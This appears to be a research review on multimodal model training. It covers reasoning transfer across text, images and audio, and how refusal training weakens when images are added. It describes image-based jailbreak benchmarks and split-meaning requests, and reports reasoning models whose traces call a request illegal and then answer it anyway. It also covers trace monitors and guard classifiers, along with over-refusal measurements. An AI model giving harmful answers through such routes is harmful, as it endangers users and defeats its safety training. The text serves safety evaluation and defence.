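Transfer from images to text would make image training more valuable, since one run would improve both abilities. Moonshot AI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on images raised Kimi K2.5's scores on text benchmarks. Comparing scores before and after the image stage can't show that the images caused the gain, because any further practice with checkable answers might help. The comparison also needs a control run that spends the same number of steps on text.

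Acuna and colleagues tested their image-trained versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the text exam MMLU-Pro and on open-ended questions about an agent's experiences in a simulated environment.

| Training on images | Text exam | Questions about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 47.6% |
| SFT | 50.8% | 48.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.1% | 56.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.0% | 39.1% |

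The abstract reports gains of 3.7 points on text and 8.8 on the agent questions, but they come from different models. The text gain came from supervised fine-tuning, and both DPO and GRPO erased it, so reinforcement learning on images didn't improve text reasoning in this study. GRPO produced the best results on most of the paper's visual tests but the worst result on the agent questions, 8.5 points below the untrained model.

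Other image data did much more harm. VLAA-Thinker scored 21.6% on text, and Virgo, which was trained on 19,000 mostly mathematical examples, scored 38.0%. All these models start from the same network, so the training data and method seem to matter more than whether the training includes images.

### Mixing domains

Joint training can preserve an ability by continuing to train it, but a problem in one task can also harm the others. Wei and colleagues trained on more than 20 text and image datasets at once without a collapse. They scored all answers by exact matching and excluded problems, such as proofs, that couldn't be scored this way. In the GLM-4.5V run described earlier, science performance collapsed after faulty verifiers for general image questions gave the model bad rewards. The GLM developers also report that training in one domain often improved others and that joint training helped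 further, so tasks don't necessarily interfere with each other when the rewards are sound.

The subject can matter as much as the modality. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on mathematics text with reinforcement learning on medical text.

| Training questions | Medical images | Mathematics with images | Mathematics in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 24.7% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics text | 58.4% | 28.1% | 88.8% |
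| Medical text | 59.2% | 26.2% | 85.7% |

Mathematics text helped in all three columns, which is why Liu and colleagues call mathematics an anchor for general reasoning. Medical text was slightly better than mathematics text for medical images. The differences on medical images are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that anyone training a model without suitable images should at least look for text on the right subject.

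### Audio and video

Acuna and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts audio as well as images, on their image questions. With SFT and DPO, accuracy on an audio benchmark rose by 1.0 point for sounds, 3.0 for music and 0.3 for speech. They didn't report GRPO results for audio. The model's text exam score rose by 4.1 points, more than any of the audio scores, so better reasoning in text is a likely explanation for the audio gains. Training on Virgo's data lowered all three audio scores by 4.6 to 12.6 points.

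In *Omni-R1* (2025), Rouditchenko and colleagues examined whether audio models need audio during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO on questions about recordings, then tested it with and without the sound. Much of the improvement came from better reasoning about the text, and fine-tuning on text questions alone also improved the audio scores. This matches the results for images, where training on blank pictures gave much of the usual gain. These results don't show that text can teach a model to tell two instruments apart.

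There is less evidence on transfer to video. The closest case here is the agent questions in Acuna and colleagues' study, where results ranged from a gain of 8.8 points to a loss of 8.5, depending on the training method. Video also requires following the order of events, a skill that neither text nor still images require. A study of transfer to video should therefore include the shuffled-frame test described earlier.

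### What a transfer claim requires

To show that reasoning moved from one modality to another, a study needs three measurements:

1. **A blind control.** This is blind accuracy before and after training, or accuracy without the sound for an audio test.
2. **Separate scores for perception and reasoning.** One average can hide a loss, as it did for VOLD on MMStar, where the overall score fell by only 0.7 points while perception fell by 4.0.
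3. **A check on the source modality.** If training on text didn't improve reasoning in text, an improvement on images must have another cause, such as clearer formatting. When training uses images, text scores show whether the model has lost anything.

The table shows what each study's main results include.

| Study | Blind control | Separate perception scores | Source modality |
|---|---|---|---|
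| Liu and colleagues | Yes, by removing questions | No | Text exam up 5.7 points |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Yes, several lower | Text mathematics up 27.9 points |
| Bousselham and colleagues | No | Yes, lower | Training reward only |
| Ji and colleagues | No | Yes, little change | Text model up 14.2 points in mathematics |
| Acuna and colleagues, audio | No | No | Image scores only for a different model |

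No study has all three. The evidence for text-to-image transfer is still fairly good, because several groups found gains with different data, and Liu and colleagues' gains persisted after excluding questions that models could answer without the image. The evidence for transfer to audio is weaker, because the differences are small and the studies had fewer controls.

### When to use text, images or both

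To find out where a model fails, a trainer can start with a few hundred questions it gets wrong and add an accurate written description of each image. If the model then answers correctly, it had probably misread the image. If it still fails, the reasoning is at fault.

When a vision-language model's errors come from faulty reasoning, training on text is the best-supported first step and needs the fewest resources, particularly in mathematics. Developers should test perception throughout this training and stop when scores start to fall. Adding a text-only teacher model is worthwhile if it uses the same token vocabulary as the student and the student has already learned from the teacher's solutions.

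To stop a model from misreading images, the trainer needs problems that the model can't solve without seeing the image. Acuna and colleagues' object questions and the matched plots described earlier both improved visual skills. If the vision encoder is the weak point, it has to be trained too.

A text stage followed by mixed training suits a model that needs both text and visual reasoning, and it produced the largest gains in visual mathematics among the results here. The trainer should keep perception questions in the mixture, test each verifier separately and check every domain for drops in performance. Copying part of an RL update takes little enough compute to be worth trying when a suitable text model already exists, but the edited model needs the same blind and perception tests as a trained one. For audio and video, training on text or images is a reasonable baseline, but the trainer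 should compare it with training on the real recordings before relying on it.

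## Checking that safe behaviour holds across modalities

Reasoning learned from text can help a model with images, as the last section showed, but refusals carry over less reliably. A vision-language model usually gets its refusals from a language model trained to refuse harmful requests in text alone. Images weaken the effect of that training in two ways. The model may answer a harmful request that it would refuse in text, simply because an image is present. An image can also supply the dangerous part of a request whose text is harmless.

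Suppose a parent asks "Is it fine to leave her here for an hour?" and attaches a photograph of a toddler strapped into a seat in a parked car. The safe response is a warning, but a model that judges the question and the photograph separately will miss the danger, because it only appears when the two are considered together.

### Why an image can weaken a refusal

Adding even a blank or irrelevant image can make a vision-language model comply with a request that its language model would refuse. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested one possible explanation: refusal training used only text, so it may not work properly when the prompt includes vectors unlike those of words. Training the projector makes image vectors usable by the language model but doesn't make them resemble word vectors. In one version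 of LLaVA, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other.

The team measured this gap in five open models by comparing the distributions of image and text vectors at every layer. They gave the models 750 harmful prompts, each with a related image, and recorded the share of unsafe responses. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe responses, with a correlation of 0.71 after fine-tuning. The gap after pretraining correlated at 0.93 with the gap after fine-tuning, so it seems to form early and persist.

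Five models are too few to establish the link. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.5 to 0.98. The team's second experiment is better evidence because it changed the gap directly. They added a penalty to pretraining:

```
loss = captioning loss
    + α × average squared distance between image and text tokens
```

The constant α keeps the penalty from dominating the captioning loss. Training with the penalty reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate by up to 16.3% on various benchmarks, without using safety examples or harming general performance. But the models date from 2023, and newer designs that learn from text and images together may have a different gap.

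Another test is to replace the image with a caption. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Think in Safety*, using captions written by a large model to test eight vision-language models. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) fell for six of the eight models. It fell from 66.5% to 48.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but rose from 38.5% to 58.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision. On a second benchmark, the Llama model's rate rose from 5.7% to 44.3%. Most of these models, but not all, are therefore less safe with images than with captions, so a developer has to measure both.

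### When the meaning is split between text and image

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests like the one about the toddler. They call it "cross-modal safety drift" when harmless text becomes a harmful request once the model takes the image into account. The image may be alarming by itself or as innocent as the text. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct responded safely to 98.3% of requests that stated the harm in words and to 53.3% of those where the image revealed it.

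The team read 200 of the model's failures, half with an unsafe image and half with a safe one. In 37% of them, the response ignored the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky object without recognizing what it implied. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave the requested advice about its parts. A response can leave out an object that the model did detect, so 37% is probably an upper limit on failures of perception. Better image recognition alone would not fix most of these failures.

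Xiao and colleagues then compared pairs of prompts with the same image and intent, where only one prompt stated the harm. The model's internal vectors for the two prompts were similar in meaning but differed along a direction associated with refusing. They also report that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of the image received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. Those shares are hard to compare, because an image usually has many more tokens than a short question and a risky object may cover only a few of them.

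Their most informative experiment changed the model's internal state. They computed a direction from two sets of requests:

```
direction = average vector for harmful text that the model refused
    − average vector for risky image requests that it answered
```

Adding this direction to the internal vectors made the model more likely to refuse risky image requests. At most layers it also encouraged refusals of harmless questions, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, two open models, the effect on risky requests was much larger. The model can evidently still refuse, but risk in an image often fails to trigger the refusal. The team then adjusted the direction to keep its effect on risky inputs while interfering less with harmless ones. They report better safety on several benchmarks with little loss of usefulness, and the method leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

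### Whether training for reasoning weakens safety

Developers usually add reasoning training to a model that has already learned to refuse. If the new training rewards only correct answers, nothing in it maintains the refusals. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five open reasoning models with the four models that other groups had built them from. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each response from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

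The average attack success rate was 28.2% for the original models and 59.5% for the reasoning models, an increase of 31.3 points (the paper's abstract gives 37.44%). The models built on Qwen2.5-VL had the largest increase, 40.1 points. The paper's most striking figure, a 25-fold increase, is for R1-Onevision alone on requests about illegal activity, where its rate rose from under 3% to over 50%. Even a modest rise from such a low starting rate would give a large ratio. The average increase for that topic was 3.8-fold.

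The table gives harm ratings before and after reasoning training, calculated as averages over the ten topics from MM-SafetyBench.

| Reasoning model | Original model | Harmful text | Attack using an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | Qwen2-VL | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
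| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

Most of the decline was on plain text. Attacks with images already worked on three of the four original models, which left less room for decline. The headline averages seem to describe the text requests, since the accompanying average harm ratings, 1.43 and 3.07, are close to those in the text column.

Mulberry-Llama is the exception. Its attack success rate fell by 4.8 points, and Fang and colleagues suggest that it could guide safer designs. But it improved only on plain text. Its harm rating under image attacks rose more than any other model's in the table, so testing it with text alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

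Lou and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with their original versions on five benchmarks. Three contain deliberate attacks, and two test safety awareness, meaning whether the model notices a risk that nobody has stated. One of the latter two, SIUO, combines harmless text with harmless images. The table gives changes in percentage points, with the attack column averaged over the three attack benchmarks.

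| Reasoning model | Attack success (lower is safer) | SIUO score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | +30.2 | −10.2 |
| Mulberry-Llama | +15.1 | +0.6 |
| R1-Onevision | +12.6 | −12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | +10.6 | +10.9 |
| LlamaV-o1 | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| LMM-R1 | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| MM-Eureka | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Attack success rose by 11.5 points on average. Kimi-VL-Thinking became easier to attack but better at detecting unstated risks, which is plausible because a longer reasoning trace gives the model more opportunity to connect the words with the picture. Kimi-VL-Thinking was the only model with a clear gain in safety awareness. The paper also lists LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka as improving, but LMM-R1 gained only 0.7 points on the second benchmark, MSSBench, and MM-Eureka gained on neither. Half the situations in MSSBench are safe, so a model that always helped would score about 50%. All seven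 reasoning models scored between 49% and 54%.

### Whether reinforcement learning is to blame

Neither study separates the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning models differ in their starting points, training data and methods, and several were trained with both. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that reinforcement learning in particular is to blame for the loss of safety. In Lou and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA-CoT, which learned by imitating worked reasoning, lost the most safety, while LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, whose developers used rule-based rewards, changed least. But Fang and colleagues tested a Qwen version of MM-Eureka and found that its harm rating on plain text more than doubled. A proper test would train the same model separately with each method, using the same questions, and measure refusals before and after.

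In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of safety on another benchmark, HADES, where attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% on R1-Onevision. They blame reinforcement learning objectives that put accuracy ahead of safety, but their comparison doesn't isolate the training method either. Although the study is from 2026, five of the six models it tested date from 2025 and the other from 2024.

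In their remedy, a separate safety model scores each step of the reasoning trace. When a step falls below a threshold, the program discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model continue. Average attack success fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista stayed at 63.5%. Intervening in the first three steps was usually enough. Without the inserted words, even the safest of 20 sampled continuations scored below the threshold. As in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the model could still refuse, but the prompt didn't trigger a refusal.

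The team chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks, so unfamiliar attacks may be harder to stop. Mathematics questions are also a weak test of over-refusal, which is harder to avoid on harmless requests that look dangerous.

The method intervenes in the trace, and the two earlier studies differ on how often harmful answers follow harmful traces. Fang and colleagues found that 93.7% of harmful answers followed a harmful trace. In Lou and colleagues' results for R1-Onevision, 41% of harmful answers followed a trace that the judge considered safe. The studies used different tests and scoring rules, but a monitor that reads only the trace could miss many harmful answers. Lou and colleagues also found traces that noted a request was illegal, described the answer as hypothetical or educational, and then provided it.

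### Training with examples of safety reasoning

Lou and colleagues tried to repair the damage with supervised fine-tuning. They took existing safety examples with images and used DeepSeek-R1 to add reasoning about the risk, based on captions and written safety guidelines. The table shows R1-Onevision's results before training, after training on this set, and after training on the same answers without the reasoning.

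| Training | FigStep attacks (lower is safer) | SIUO (higher is safer) | MSSBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 17.3% | 48.9% |
| Answers only | 20.8% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Reasoning and answers | 15.8% | 71.3% | 66.3% |

The answers alone produced most of the improvement, but they also led the model to refuse briefly, without explanation. The MSSBench result is the most informative about over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score about 50%, as would one that always helped. The score of 66.3% therefore means the model got somewhat better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones.

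### Separate signals for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning can also train for safety directly. With a single preference score, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm in every comparison, and the trained model can't recover how they weighed the two. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separated them for text models. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to images, using a dataset with separate judgements of which response is more helpful and which is safer.

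They train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The reward model learns from comparisons in the usual way. A score learned only from comparisons has no fixed zero, so a limit on it would be meaningless. The cost model therefore also learns to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Training then aims to maximise average reward while keeping costs at or below zero.

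To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward:

```
objective = average reward − λ × average cost

λ ← λ + α × (average cost − b), kept between 0 and a maximum
```

Here b is the allowed cost and α sets how fast λ changes. If the policy's responses are too harmful on average, λ rises and harm is penalised more heavily. Once they are safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

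Suppose a risky request has two possible responses, each scored as its reward minus λ times its cost. In this invented example, full compliance has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal that explains the danger has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.5, compliance scores 2 and the refusal 1.5. With λ = 1, compliance scores 1 and the refusal 2. The refusal scores higher whenever λ is above two thirds.

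In Ji and colleagues' tests, results with a fixed λ depended heavily on its value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. When λ changed during training, the win rates for helpfulness and safety both ended near 70%, whatever the starting value of λ. Training could collapse without the upper limit on λ.

Ji and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's responses with those of its starting model, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. Safety and helpfulness both rose in all 15 cases. The averages below are calculated from the separate results.

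| Starting model | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The abstract reports gains of about 34% in both helpfulness and safety. These appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, which would mean a rise to 67%, or 17 percentage points. Some single-objective methods produced safer models. On the team's own benchmark, PPO with only the safety signal gave LLaVA-1.5 a safety win rate of 95.7%, compared with 57.9% for the combined method. DPO with only the helpfulness signal reduced the safety win rate to 23.5%. The combined method is therefore a compromise that sacrifices neither goal, and a developer whose priority is preventing harm might accept less helpfulness.

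The limit is meant to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but λ responds to the average cost, so very safe responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes the original text method for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. The cost model also makes mistakes. With 5,000 training pairs, it ranked 54.5% of comparisons correctly, barely better than guessing, while the reward model reached 82.2%. With 30,000 pairs, it reached 80.4% and put 89.7% of responses on the correct side of zero. The policy can exploit the remaining errors. A win rate also doesn't measure how often the trained model still gives harmful answers.

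### Safety judgements that transfer in a classifier

Collecting safety data for every modality is expensive, so it would help if judgements learned from some modalities applied to others. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a guard model, which classifies content as safe or unsafe for another system. The guard was Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on safety labels and written explanations for text, images, video and audio. One experiment left one modality at a time out of training and tested the guard on it. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags.

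| Tested modality | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Images | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| Video | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| Audio | 64.6% | 65.1% |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered the score by at most 3.4 points. The plain averages are 77.5% and 75.8%, although the paper reports 81.8% and 79.4%. Untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 56.3% on images in the paper's main tests, so if the test sets are comparable, the guard probably learned something about images from the other modalities. The audio result is less independent than it looks, because one of its two test sets is a spoken copy of a text set.

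The explanations mattered most when the guard had to combine inputs. Training on labels alone lowered its accuracy on requests that paired text with video or audio, while training with explanations raised its accuracy on those requests and on ones that paired text with images.

This is good evidence that a classifier can apply a concept of harm to a new modality. A policy has a harder task than labelling content, because it has to recognize the harm and then withhold an answer that its other training encourages. The firearm case and the traces in which the model called a request illegal before answering it are failures of the second step. To test transfer in a policy, a developer would train it to refuse using text alone and then measure how it responds to harmful requests with images.

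An external guard can still protect a deployed policy, but it can raise false alarms. Ji and colleagues' best guard wrongly flagged 20% of safe examples, and a simpler version flagged 47%.

### A paired test

To find out which problem a model has, an evaluator can present the same request in three forms:

1. **Text:** "Is it fine to leave my two-year-old in a parked car for an hour?"
2. **Text with an irrelevant image:** the same question beside a picture of a bowl of fruit.
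3. **Split meaning:** "Is it fine to leave her here for an hour?" with the photograph of the toddler in the car.

Each form needs a harmless counterpart that differs from it as little as possible. In this example, the counterpart could ask about leaving the child at a nursery, with a photograph of the nursery in the split version. The first two forms test whether the mere presence of an image weakens refusals, and the third tests whether the model combines the two inputs. The harmless counterparts show whether the model has simply learned to refuse more often, which can happen when the reward for refusing is too high, as described earlier.

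A model can also fail to understand a request that is split between text and an image. *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) scored understanding separately from refusal and included a set of harmless requests. Four older open models understood the harmless requests almost perfectly as text, but much less well when part of the meaning was in an image. A model that can't read a dangerous request looks safe, but it may become more dangerous when its vision improves.

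The following counts are invented. A developer tests 100 harmful requests and their 100 twins before and after safety training. Refusals and suitable warnings count as safe.

| Stage and form | Harmful: safe / complied / misunderstood | Twin: helped / refused / misunderstood | Safe minus twin refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, text | 95 / 5 / 0 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 91 |
| Before, irrelevant image | 80 / 20 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 | 75 |
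| Before, split | 50 / 35 / 15 | 80 / 5 / 15 | 45 |
| After, text | 97 / 3 / 0 | 93 / 7 / 0 | 90 |
| After, irrelevant image | 95 / 5 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 87 |
| After, split | 82 / 8 / 10 | 52 / 38 / 10 | 44 |

Compliance with harmful split requests fell from 35 to 8, but refusals of their harmless twins rose from 5 to 38. The last column, which subtracts those refusals from the safe responses to harmful requests, hardly changed. The model became more cautious about split requests without getting better at distinguishing the harmful ones from the harmless ones. It did improve on requests with an irrelevant image, where the same column rose from 75 to 87.

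The two problems need different training data. If an irrelevant image weakens refusals, the developer can add unrelated pictures to text requests that the model already refuses. For split requests, the training data should include both the harmful version and its harmless twin, so that the model gains no advantage by refusing everything. The caption test from the last section can show whether the model misread the picture or missed what it implied.

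Scoring needs a judge that reads the whole response. Downer and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, including single words such as "illegal". That rule would count a response as a refusal even if it called the request illegal and then answered it, and it could miss a good warning that uses none of the phrases. The evaluator should also score the trace and the answer separately.

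A real test needs several hundred pairs, because with 100 the standard error on a rate of 35% is almost 5 percentage points. Developers should also publish separate results for text and image requests. At the rates in Xiao and colleagues' pilot, a benchmark with nine text requests for every image request would rate the model 93.8% safe overall, although it failed on almost half the requests with images.
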